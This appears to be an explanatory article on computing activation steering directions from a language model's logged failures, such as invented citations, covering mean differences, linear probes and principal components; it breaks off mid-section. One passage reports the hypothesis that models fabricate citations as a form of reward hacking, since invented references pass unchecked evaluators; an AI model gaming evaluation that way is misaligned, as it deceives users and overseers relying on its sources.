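# Building steering directions from logged model failures

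## What does it mean to build a steering direction from failures?

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal state, and uses them to produce each word of its output. A steering direction is a list of numbers, or vector, that researchers add to this state to change what the model does, such as making it refuse more requests or answer in German. The model's weights stay the same. Building a steering direction from failures means computing it from the model's own outputs that someone labelled as bad. Researchers record the model's internal state on those outputs, compare it with the state on good outputs, and turn the difference into a vector.

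A language model asked for literature on a narrow topic may invent a reference, giving plausible authors, a journal and a year for an article that doesn't exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarises an early count by Walters and Wilder, who had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Those models are several generations old, but newer ones still fabricate citations, though less often, according to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026). Anyone running a model today can therefore expect to find such failures in its logs.

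### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has one vector for each token position, called an activation. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open Meta model used in several steering studies, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*).

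A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It adds to it. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, writes the passage from layer ℓ to the next one as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step for clarity:

mₗ = hₗ + attention(hₗ and the activations at earlier positions)

hₗ₊₁ = mₗ + MLP(mₗ)

Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each position separately. The running sum h is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

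Steering interferes with this sum. At a chosen layer one replaces h by

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering direction and α the strength. A positive α pushes the activation along v, a negative α pushes it the opposite way, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. With two numbers in place of 4,096, an activation of (3, 1), a direction of (−1, 2) and a strength of 0.5 give (2.5, 2). Because every later layer only adds to the stream, the term αv stays in the sum all the way up, along with whatever the later layers compute in response to it. One needs access to the model's internals to do any of this, so a log of failures from a model that one can reach only through a chat window is no help in steering that model.

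Using a single vector to steer something as complicated as making up a reference relies on the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept or behaviour corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and moving along that direction strengthens it. Braun separates a weak version (some features work this way) from a strong one (nearly all do) and judges the strong version almost certainly false for transformers. Whether a given model has a usable direction for fabrication therefore has to be tested. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models produced inconsistent author lists for references they had fabricated but recalled the author lists of real references accurately. Some information that separates the two cases is therefore probably in the model, although this does not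 show that it corresponds to a single direction.

### Four papers from 2023

Before 2023, researchers on image generation had already shifted activations along a direction that corresponds to smiling, and by 2022 others were searching for steering vectors in language models by gradient descent, a slow numerical optimisation. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, dropped the optimisation. They ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations while it continued a different text. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, to find directions inside individual attention heads (the parallel units that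 make up attention). Shifting those heads raised the truthfulness of the Alpaca model from 32.5% to 65.1%. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, gave the wider field its name and extracted directions for honesty, emotion and many other concepts, typically from 5 to 128 examples. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which later papers often cite as Rimsky et al. (2024), averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, and many later studies start from their method.

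All four started from hand-picked prompts, benchmark answers, or questions that people or other models wrote for the purpose, rather than from a log of a model's mistakes.

### From a log to a direction

In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) carried out the whole procedure with real failures. Their model, π0.5, turns camera images and an instruction into robot arm movements rather than text, but the same steps apply to invented citations. They placed the model in simulated scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds or rearranged objects and chose 15 tasks at which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. For each task, they logged up to ten successful and ten failed runs.

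The first step is to collect outputs. The log has to keep each answer with its whole prompt, including any hidden instructions. Running the saved text through the model again then reproduces the activations, because in these models the activation at a position depends only on the text up to that position.

The next step is to label the outputs. A person can look up each reference, or a program can search for it in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications. A second language model can also act as judge. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models answer TruthfulQA questions and used another model, QwQ-32B, to sort the answers into truthful and hallucinated. For a different direction, meant to shorten a model's reasoning, they took the longest and shortest 5% of its reasoning traces, which required no judge. The outputs labelled as bad form the failure set.

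The next step is to collect good outputs to compare with the failures. For citations, these would be real references from the same model, preferably in answers to the same prompts. A failure and a good output that share a prompt make a contrastive pair. If the invented references are all about medieval law and the real ones are about machine learning, the resulting vector may capture the difference in subject (a confound) instead of the fabrication.

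Building a direction also requires choosing which tokens and which layer to record activations from. Panickssery and colleagues used a single token, the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Li and colleagues used the last token of the answer, and Sun and colleagues averaged over all tokens of the response. Averaging over a whole literature review would mix the invented title with a lot of text unrelated to the error. Reading only the tokens of the reference is more specific, but by the end of the title the model is already committed to the invented reference, so the moment just before the first author's name might matter more. Lei and colleagues faced a similar problem with robots, because a failed run usually starts out fine. They therefore labelled a failed run as failure only from the point where the robot's hand left the space through which the successful runs had moved. Panickssery and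 colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version.

The simplest way to compute v from the activations is to take the mean difference, the average activation of one set minus the average of the other. Another is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that separates failures from good outputs by their activations, and use its weight vector as v. One can also pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. These dictionary vectors are called SAE features, and one steers with those that distinguish the failures from the good outputs.

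The direction's sign and strength still have to be chosen. Testing the sign on held-out data is safer than assuming that subtracting a failure direction will help. Lei and colleagues steered with the weights of a classifier that predicted failure, and in six of the 15 tasks they ended up adding the weights instead of subtracting them. Five of those six tasks improved. They guess that the vector tracks some factor that a task may need more or less of. Strength has no natural unit, because activations grow longer from layer to layer. Lei and colleagues measured it as a share of the activation's own length, tried five values between 3% and 20%, and kept the best for each task. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers.

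The last step is to test the direction on new prompts. In the robot experiments, the average success rate rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, while a random direction left it at 44.0%, so the gain depended on the choice of direction. However, those tests repeated the tasks from which Lei and colleagues had built the directions. The equivalent for citations would be to ask the model the same questions again, which is a much easier test than asking about subjects that aren't in the log. It also matters which data guided the earlier choices. Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer using the same 50 held-out questions on which they reported results, which probably inflated those results slightly. Sun and colleagues instead split TruthfulQA into separate parts for building the vector and evaluating it.

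This test is necessary even when steering clearly has an effect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction, including a probe's weights and the difference between successful and unsuccessful answers. The effect grew with steering strength, as it should, but the outputs changed in ways that weren't intended. The evaluations were too small to give a good estimate of how often steering fails, but they do show that a vector can strongly affect a model without fixing the failure.

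### How logged failures differ from examples written to order

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions for their hallucination direction. One question is whether the Marauder's Map, a magical object from the Harry Potter books, played a role in the United States entering the First World War. The model processes the question twice, once with the letter of the false answer at the end and once with the letter of the true one, and never has to produce either letter. These pairs are very clean because the two texts differ by a single token. But the vector comes from the model processing a letter that someone else chose, and it is an open question how much the model's state then resembles its state when it makes up an article on medieval law.

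An example about citations can still miss the failure of interest. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) contains one such example, written for fine-tuning rather than steering. The prompt gives a paper's title, year and sole author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and asks for a sentence introducing the paper. The target answer adds Stuart Russell as a co-author. This trains the model to contradict correct information in its prompt, whereas a model that invents references in ordinary use usually has no such information in its prompt.

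Some studies fall in between. They use on-policy text, meaning text generated by the model being steered, but they instruct the model to fail. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the model writes one answer under well-meaning standing instructions and another under malicious ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows Chen and colleagues (2025) and does much the same for hallucination, using instructions that encourage the model to hallucinate. The model's activations when it makes things up on request may well differ from those when it does so while trying to help.

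Logged failures avoid that worry, because they are the model's own text, produced in the conditions where it went wrong. But they are awkward in almost every other respect, and there are often few of them. Panickssery and colleagues had between 290 and 1,000 pairs per behaviour. Lei and colleagues had at most ten failures per task, and sometimes fewer where the robot rarely failed. If a model fabricates one reference in a hundred, someone has to check about a thousand references to find ten failures.

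The labels are also noisy. A logged reference has to be checked before it can be labeled, whereas a question that GPT-4 writes with one true and one false answer comes already labeled. A registry search can miss a real but obscure book or match an invented title to a similar real one. Walters and Wilder found that fabricated references often attach real authors to fictitious titles, which makes them hard to spot by eye. Judge models also make mistakes. Li and colleagues found that the standard automatic judge for TruthfulQA slightly overestimated truthfulness compared with human ratings.

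Logged failures can also have different causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* separates questions whose real sources are obscure from questions that have no correct source. A model that fabricates only because it cannot retrieve the reference should behave similarly on both. Another hypothesis is that training pushed the model towards fabrication, since an invented citation looks as good as a real one to any evaluator who does not check. A single log could easily contain failures of both kinds, and a single vector built from it would average over them. Lei and colleagues saw a similar mixture in their robot, which reached for the wrong object in some tasks and chose the right object but let it slip in others.

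Finally, failures cluster by subject. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes an economics study in which GPT-3.5's citations became less reliable as the prompts became more specialised, and *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that model-generated references are heavily skewed towards highly cited papers. An unsorted log will therefore tend to contain invented references on narrow subjects and real ones on famous work. Someone writing examples for the purpose can balance the subjects in advance, but someone using a log has to balance them afterwards by choosing which good outputs to compare with the failures.

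## How does subtracting average activations produce a direction?

The mean difference takes two averages and one subtraction. Write f₁, …, fₘ for the activations recorded on the failure set and g₁, …, gₙ for those recorded on the comparison set, all from the same layer. Then

v = mean(good) − mean(failures) = (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n − (f₁ + … + fₘ)/m

Subtracting the average activation of the failures from that of the good outputs gives a vector that points from the first average to the second. Adding this vector with a positive strength therefore moves an activation towards the good outputs. The subtraction removes anything that both sets share on average, such as being in English.

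Suppose a model answered three prompts twice each, inventing a reference once and giving a real one once. With activations of only two numbers, the log might look like this:

| Prompt | Failure | Good output | Good − failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval law | (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (1, 3) |
| Soil chemistry | (4, 0) | (4, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Machine learning | (7, 2) | (6, 5) | (−1, 3) |
| Average | (4, 1) | (4, 4) | (0, 3) |

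The first number depends mostly on the subject, and the second is higher when the reference is real. Subtracting the averages gives v = (4, 4) − (4, 1) = (0, 3).

### What pairing changes

Averaging the last column also gives (0, 3). With complete pairs this always happens, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms:

(1/n) Σ (gᵢ − fᵢ) = (1/n) Σ gᵢ − (1/n) Σ fᵢ

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the mean of the differences and the difference of the means as separate methods, but they give the same vector when every pair is complete. v would stay the same even if the law failure were matched with the chemistry answer.

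Pairing does change which outputs enter the averages. Suppose the machine learning prompt never produced a real reference. Subtracting the average of all the failures from the average of the remaining good outputs gives (3, 3.5) − (4, 1) = (−1, 2.5). Most of that −1 comes from the subject, since machine learning now appears only among the failures. Dropping the unmatched failure gives (0.5, 3), which is closer to the original but discards a third of the failures. Pairing also reduces noise. Along any axis, the variance of v is the variance of the good outputs plus that of the failures minus twice their covariance, all divided by the number of pairs. A shared prompt usually makes the covariance positive, which lowers the variance of v.

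Some studies filter the pairs further. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used a judge model to rate each response from 0 to 100 for the trait, and kept a pair only if its two scores fell on opposite sides of 50. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) matched each activation from one set with its nearest neighbour in the other, reusing neighbours where needed. The average of these differences no longer equals the difference of the means, because some comparison activations count more than once.

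When no matched examples exist, a common shortcut, according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), is to compare the examples of a behaviour with the whole dataset. For a log that holds only failures and good outputs, with failures making up a share p, this changes less than one might expect:

mean(all) − mean(failures) = (1 − p) × (mean(good) − mean(failures))

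The direction is the same and only the length shrinks.

There is also a formal argument for the mean. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, asked which single vector, added to every negative example, brings it closest to its positive partner in average squared distance. Writing dᵢ for the differences and d̄ for their mean, the error splits into two parts:

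average of ‖dᵢ − v‖² = average of ‖dᵢ − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖²

The first part is the disagreement among the pairs, which no single vector can reduce. Only the second part depends on v, and it vanishes when v = d̄. The mean difference is therefore the best vector for matching activations, which isn't the same as fixing behaviour.

### Tokens, layer and length

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied the text and the tokens from which they took activations, while keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. They steered three models towards targets such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry, refusing and giving nonsensical answers, using text written to order rather than logged failures. For each choice they kept the best layer and strength, then averaged the success rates over models, targets and ways of building the vector:

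| Text that the model processed | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best direction came from activations at the last token of the prompt, before any of the target behaviour had appeared. Ye and colleagues conclude that a useful direction comes more from the model's state when it is about to do something than from its state afterwards.

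This is hard to copy with logged failures. The original prompts contained an instruction, such as answering with lots of emoji, so activations at the last prompt token could already reflect the planned response, whereas a logged prompt rarely instructs the model to invent a reference. And if a failure and a good output share a prompt, their activations at its last token are identical, because later tokens can't affect them, so the difference is exactly zero. Using activations from that token therefore requires taking the failures and good outputs from different prompts, which loses the main benefit of pairing.

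Other studies favour averaging over the response. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports that for directions representing personal values, an average over all response tokens steered better than the first, middle or last five. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) also found that averaging worked better than using the last token for directions that represent a language. *SYNC* (2026) explains that averaging suits personas because the whole response expresses a persona, rather than any one token. An invented reference is confined to a smaller part of the response, so these results may not apply to it. The choice of tokens still matters. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) tested 512 concepts and found large differences between tokens, whether the direction came from a mean difference,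 a principal component or a classifier.

There are two ways to average over tokens. Hiramatsu and colleagues pooled the tokens of all responses, which gives a 600-token response twenty times the weight of a 30-token one. Averaging within each response first weights all responses equally. The two methods can produce quite different vectors if the failures include a few very long responses.

Im and Li got their best results around layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, as Panickssery and colleagues had. Im and Li also compared four places within a layer, and the residual stream after both additions generally worked best.

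Dividing each difference by its length before averaging stops one unusually long difference from dominating the average, but it requires paired activations. In the example above, it leaves the direction unchanged. Braun found that the lengths clustered fairly symmetrically around a single peak in all 36 of the written datasets he studied, so dividing by length would probably have had little effect there.

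Rescaling the finished vector changes only how large a push a given strength produces. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, scaled their vectors to length 1 and then multiplied them by the typical activation length at that layer. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that Panickssery and colleagues gave the vectors for different behaviours a common length, whereas Turner and colleagues left theirs unscaled. A strength of 2 therefore produces a push of a different size in each paper.

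### The first principal component of the differences

Zou and colleagues used the first principal component of the paired differences, the line along which they vary most, instead of their mean. The usual computation first subtracts the mean from every difference, which removes what the pairs have in common. In the example, subtracting (0, 3) leaves (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−1, 0). The first component is then (1, 0), at right angles to the mean difference, and steering along it would change the subject.

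Im and Li note that in the extreme case, where all differences are identical, the subtraction leaves nothing and the component is undefined. They saw something close to the right-angle case in real activations from multiple-choice questions about whether a model accepts correction.

Without that subtraction, the component is often very different because it reflects both the mean and the spread around it. If the mean is long compared with the spread, the component points in nearly the same direction as the mean. In the example, the two directions are exactly the same. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) calls the near-match a folk theorem and proves that centring doesn't change the component's direction if the centred component is parallel to the mean. Ong and colleagues observed the near-match in their steering data.

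*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers a version of PCA that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both activations. This leaves half the difference and its negative, which average to zero, so the result is the same as running PCA on the uncentred differences. "PCA of the differences" can therefore mean a direction close to the mean difference or one unrelated to it, depending on whether the differences are centred.

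A principal component also defines only a line, so its sign and length are arbitrary. *EasySteer* picks the direction along that line in which the positive examples lie on average. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a variant that aligns the signs of several centred components, weights them by the variance they explain, adds them and rescales the sum to the length of the mean difference.

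### Spread and mixed causes

The mean difference doesn't account for how widely each set scatters. Suppose the averages differ by 2 on each of two numbers, so v = (2, 2). If the first number has a standard deviation of 10 within each set and the second only 0.5, the second is far more informative, but v weights them equally. Braun measured this with the discriminability index, which is the gap between the two sets' averages along a direction divided by the standard deviation within the sets along it. In this example, the index is about 0.4 along v and 4 along the second number alone, if the two numbers vary independently. In his 36 datasets, steering worked better where the index along v was higher.

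A linear probe can account for the spread of the activations, but a direction that separates the classes better does not necessarily steer the model better. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) still subtracts the averages, then suppresses directions along which other classes in the data also vary, because these may reflect topic, style or length.

A more serious problem is that a failure log can mix failures with different causes. Suppose users marked answers as bad, half because they rambled and half because they were too curt. The activations average (4, 2) for good answers, (7, 1.8) for rambling ones and (1, 1.8) for curt ones. The rambling answers need a correction of (−3, 0.2) and the curt ones need (3, 0.2). These corrections average to (0, 0.2), which is about 7% as long as either. Scaled to length 1, the result is (0, 1), which looks like any other steering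 direction but doesn't make answers longer or shorter. It may capture a small fault that both kinds share, or it may be noise.

Corrections can partly cancel even when the causes of failure aren't exactly opposed. If two equally common failure types have corrections of the same length at an angle θ to each other, the average has cos(θ/2) times that length, which is 71% at 90 degrees and 26% at 150 degrees. The length of v is therefore worth recording before rescaling. Comparing it with the lengths of the individual differences helps show whether v is short because the differences cancel or because they are short themselves. Braun found that the differences were both shorter on average and more scattered in direction in the datasets where steering worked worst.

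Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured agreement as the cosine between each difference and v, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. Higher agreement predicted larger and more reliable steering effects. Steering moved about a third of all test samples the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Each dataset contained written multiple-choice questions about one behaviour, and an unsorted log could well be more mixed.

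Real failures provide some evidence of this. In one of Lei and colleagues' robot tasks, the arm was supposed to pick up alphabet soup but mostly took butter. In a variant of the scene, it took salad dressing. When they used a direction built from the butter mistakes on the variant, it lowered the success rate to 46%. They built the direction from classifier weights, but averaging the two sets of failures would have combined the same conflicting corrections. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that in failed runs of AI agents, the signal was spread over many directions that each shifted a little. The one exception was a set of school mathematics problems, where a single direction was enough.

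Components can also cancel within a vector built from a single label. Hiramatsu and colleagues found that a mean-difference vector for strengthening one behaviour contained a component that worked against it. In three of four combinations of model and layer, the full vector had no effect in the intended direction. Removing the opposing component clearly strengthened the effect at the earlier layer of both models.

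One remedy is to sort the failures by cause and compute a direction for each group. *Topological Steering* (2026) tries to automate this for refusals by looking for stable clusters of activations and computing a direction for each.

### Derailed answers from Llama

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) applied the plain mean difference to a model's own lapses. Jalal-Kamali gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 100 short requests written for the study, such as a request to comfort a friend whose father had just died. The model "derailed" on 42 of them, nearly always by asking a clarifying question instead of answering. Five other language models assigned the labels by majority vote. Nobody had told the model to derail, so these are on-policy outputs like those in a log. A clarifying question isn't necessarily a bad response, though, and Jalal-Kamali doesn't claim that it is.

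He recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, split the 100 items in half, and used one half to compute

v = mean(derailed) − mean(other)

at layer 40 of 80, scaled to length 1. The subtraction runs from the other answers to the derailed ones, so here a negative strength steers away from the failure. Only about twenty derailed prompts went into it. On the 50 held-out items he added αv at every token position, and the same judging procedure labelled the new answers, this time with Llama among the judges. Leaving out its votes changed no rate by more than two percentage points.

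| Strength α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derailed answers | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The rate rises at every step, but the added vectors were large. At the extremes, they were as long as the median activation at that layer, which has a length of 12.1. Jalal-Kamali describes the text as still fluent and on task, but he reports only how often the model derailed, not how good the replacement answers were.

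He also removed the direction instead of adding it, by subtracting each activation's component along v at all 80 layers. Derailed answers on the 50 held-out items fell from 21 to 9. When he swapped the halves and computed a new direction, they fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction left 19 derailed answers in the first run and 23 in the second. The two directions, built from separate prompts, had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result didn't depend much on which half he used. This is good evidence that about twenty failures of one kind can be enough to build a useful direction, at least for new prompts of the same sort.

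It is less certain what the direction represents. The derailed prompts were more ambiguous than the others, and a classifier could predict the derailments with 72% accuracy from the activations of a much smaller Llama model that had never produced these answers. Accuracy was 87% using the large model's own activations, and chance was 50%. So v probably contains some general representation of ambiguous prompts along with whatever makes this model ask a question. Pairing answers to the same prompt could not have separated the two at this token, because both answers would have had the same activation there.

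## Why can the best detector of failures be a poor steering direction?

A classifier could predict Llama's derailed answers from the activations of another model that never derailed, so detecting a failure in the activations doesn't mean finding its cause. This matters when steering with a linear probe, because the probe is trained only to detect failures.

### Training a probe

A linear probe gives each activation h a score, w·h + b. It multiplies every number in h by a weight, adds the products, and adds a constant b. In logistic regression, the most common kind of probe, a function σ squeezes the score into a probability:

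P(good output) = σ(w·h + b)

Training finds the w and b that make the actual labels most probable, while a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² discourages large weights. This penalty (regularisation) is necessary because a log holds few examples compared with the thousands of numbers in an activation. With 50 failures, 50 good outputs and 4,096 numbers per activation, some direction will almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the labels were random. Testing the probe on held-out examples is therefore the only way to tell whether it has found a real difference between them.

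Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes on activations from two models' step-by-step reasoning about 25 tasks. They copied the activation at each reasoning token into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the activation as failed if that answer was wrong. They divided the questions into five groups and tested each probe on the group left out of its training. Splitting by question matters because activations from the same chain of reasoning resemble each other. They also balanced the two classes, rescaled each activation dimension to a standard deviation of 1 so that the most variable ones wouldn't dominate, and chose the regularization penalty on held-out questions.

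The usual measure of detection is AUROC, the probability that a random good example scores higher than a random failure. Random guessing gives 0.5. The probes averaged 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Good examples were more common early in the reasoning, so a probe might have scored well from position alone. But control probes that could use only position reached about 0.55 and 0.53, so most of the signal did not come from position.

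To turn the weights into a direction, one first divides each weight by the standard deviation of the activation coordinate it multiplies, if the coordinates were rescaled, and then scales the vector to length 1. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* also multiplies the result by the gap between the two sets' averages along that direction, so a strength of 1 moves an activation by exactly that gap.

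### How the weights cancel noise

Let Δμ be the mean difference, good minus failures, and Σ the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much each number varies inside the two sets and which numbers vary together. For any direction w, the average scores of the two sets differ by w·Δμ, and the scores within a set have variance wᵀΣw. The Fisher discriminant is the direction that maximises

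(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

This ratio is the square of the discriminability index that Braun used. At the maximum its derivative is zero, which requires Σw to be a multiple of Δμ. The length of w doesn't matter, so

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Logistic regression gives the same direction under the standard assumption that both sets follow normal distributions with the same covariance. The quadratic terms in h then cancel in the ratio of the two densities, so the log-odds of a good output are (Σ⁻¹Δμ)·h plus a constant. With enough data, a logistic probe recovers those weights.

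Take two numbers with

Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and Δμ = (1, 0)

The first number averages 1 higher in good outputs, and the second has the same average in both sets. Within each set, their correlation is 0.9. The inverse of Σ is proportional to [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]], so w is proportional to (1, −0.9). The probe therefore gives a large negative weight to the second number, even though its average is the same in both sets.

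This makes sense for detection. Suppose the second number tracks how technical the subject is, and the first depends on both that and whether the reference is real. Subtracting 0.9 times the second number from the first removes most of the subject's effect, leaving a clearer signal of whether the reference is real. The discriminability index rises from 1 along Δμ to 2.3 along w, which for normal distributions raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95.

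Adding w to an activation, however, cancels nothing. It raises the first number and lowers the second by almost as much, so it also makes the subject less technical. The two numbers nearly always rise and fall together in the data, so the later layers may rarely have received the resulting combination.

Multiplying the weights by the covariance recovers the mean difference, up to its length:

Σw = (1 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.19, 0)

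Haufe and colleagues described this correction in 2014 for brain imaging, where researchers had been reading classifier weights as maps of brain activity. Mehrafarin and Konstas applied it to their probes, and the corrected vectors had a median cosine similarity of 0.99 with the mean difference. The uncorrected weights had cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.23 with the corrected vectors in the two models, so the probe and the mean difference can be very different directions.

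### Detection and steering on the same scale

Li and colleagues in 2023 and Marks and Tegmark in 2024 had already found cases where the mean difference steered better than a trained probe. Those comparisons involved two fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, filled in the range between them with

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length 1

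where I is the identity matrix. Adding λI also solves a practical problem, since Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than numbers in an activation. A small λ gives a direction suited to detection, and as λ grows the direction approaches Δμ. The unit for λ is τ, the average variance of a single number within the classes. In the example above τ is 1, and the family looks like this:

| λ | Direction before scaling | Discriminability index | Cosine with Δμ |
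|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.9) | 2.3 | 0.74 |
| τ | (1, −0.45) | 1.6 | 0.91 |
| 10τ | (1, −0.08) | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| ∞ | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Sadeghi and Becker tested the family on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used TruthfulQA's reference answers, labelled true or false, for truthfulness and positive and negative Yelp reviews for sentiment, rather than logged failures. They computed the directions from this formula instead of training probes. They counted steering towards truth as effective if it raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the odds of positive against negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

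A direction can look effective simply because the push along it is larger. The comparison therefore used pushes that changed the model's next-word predictions by the same amount for every direction, measured on 200 neutral sentences.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detector was.

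The size of this loss depends on the concept and on the texts. In the main experiment, the texts used to compute the directions differed from the steering prompts. For example, the sentiment directions came from up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the added phrase. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the experiment with matching texts. They chose the best λ on one half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other half. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

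| Concept and model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best λ, original texts | Best λ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 21% | 29% | 101% | 104% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 19% | 110% | 108% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 130% | 107% | 187% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 76% | 22% | 131% | 103% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% | 156% | 131% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% | 127% | 99% |

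With the original texts, the best detector of truthfulness had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27–56%, but with matched texts that gain vanished in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The low matched figures at λ = τ slightly exaggerate the weakness of sentiment detectors, because with shorter texts the best detector moved towards the mean difference, as far as λ = 32τ in Llama.

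For truthfulness on Gemma, by contrast, the direction at λ = τ beat the mean difference by 30%. Matching the texts meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt, and the mean difference then lost about two thirds of its effect, which accounts for most of the gap. So one can't assume that the mean difference is always the safer choice.

A simple calculation explains most of the pattern if we assume that only the part of a push along Δμ changes the behaviour. Directions at the detection end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, so less than half of each push was useful. The limit on side effects allowed these pushes to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long, but that didn't make up for the loss. The calculation correctly located the best steering directions in all six cases. It underestimated the effects in Gemma, where the mean difference contains a large component that helps with neither detection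 nor steering.

These results concern small changes in likelihood, and the true answer can become more likely without the model choosing it. The truthfulness directions also came from the same benchmark as the test questions. For a third concept, whether the model can answer a question, the detector steered nearly as well as the mean difference in two of the three models.

### Weights that change with the sample

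Probe weights also depend more on which examples are in the log than the mean difference does. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained every probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, so any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions. The median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, an angle of about 34 degrees. For the mean difference, it was 0.99, or about 8 degrees.

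Most of those tasks had 250 questions and supplied tens of thousands of activations. A log with thirty failures would probably give much less stable weights.

A stable direction can still be useless for steering. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question from its successful and failed activations, which requires knowing the right answer. Turning the model's activation towards these directions raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they steered with the average of the directions over a task, accuracy stayed at 46%, even on the questions used to compute the average. They didn't steer with the probe weights, so their results don't show which method would steer better.

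### Directions that the model doesn't use

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how a probe can detect something accurately through directions that have no effect on the model's output. They studied linear regression, which predicts a quantity instead of a label. Along each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

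where n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, λ is 0 and the weight can become very large wherever the activations hardly vary.

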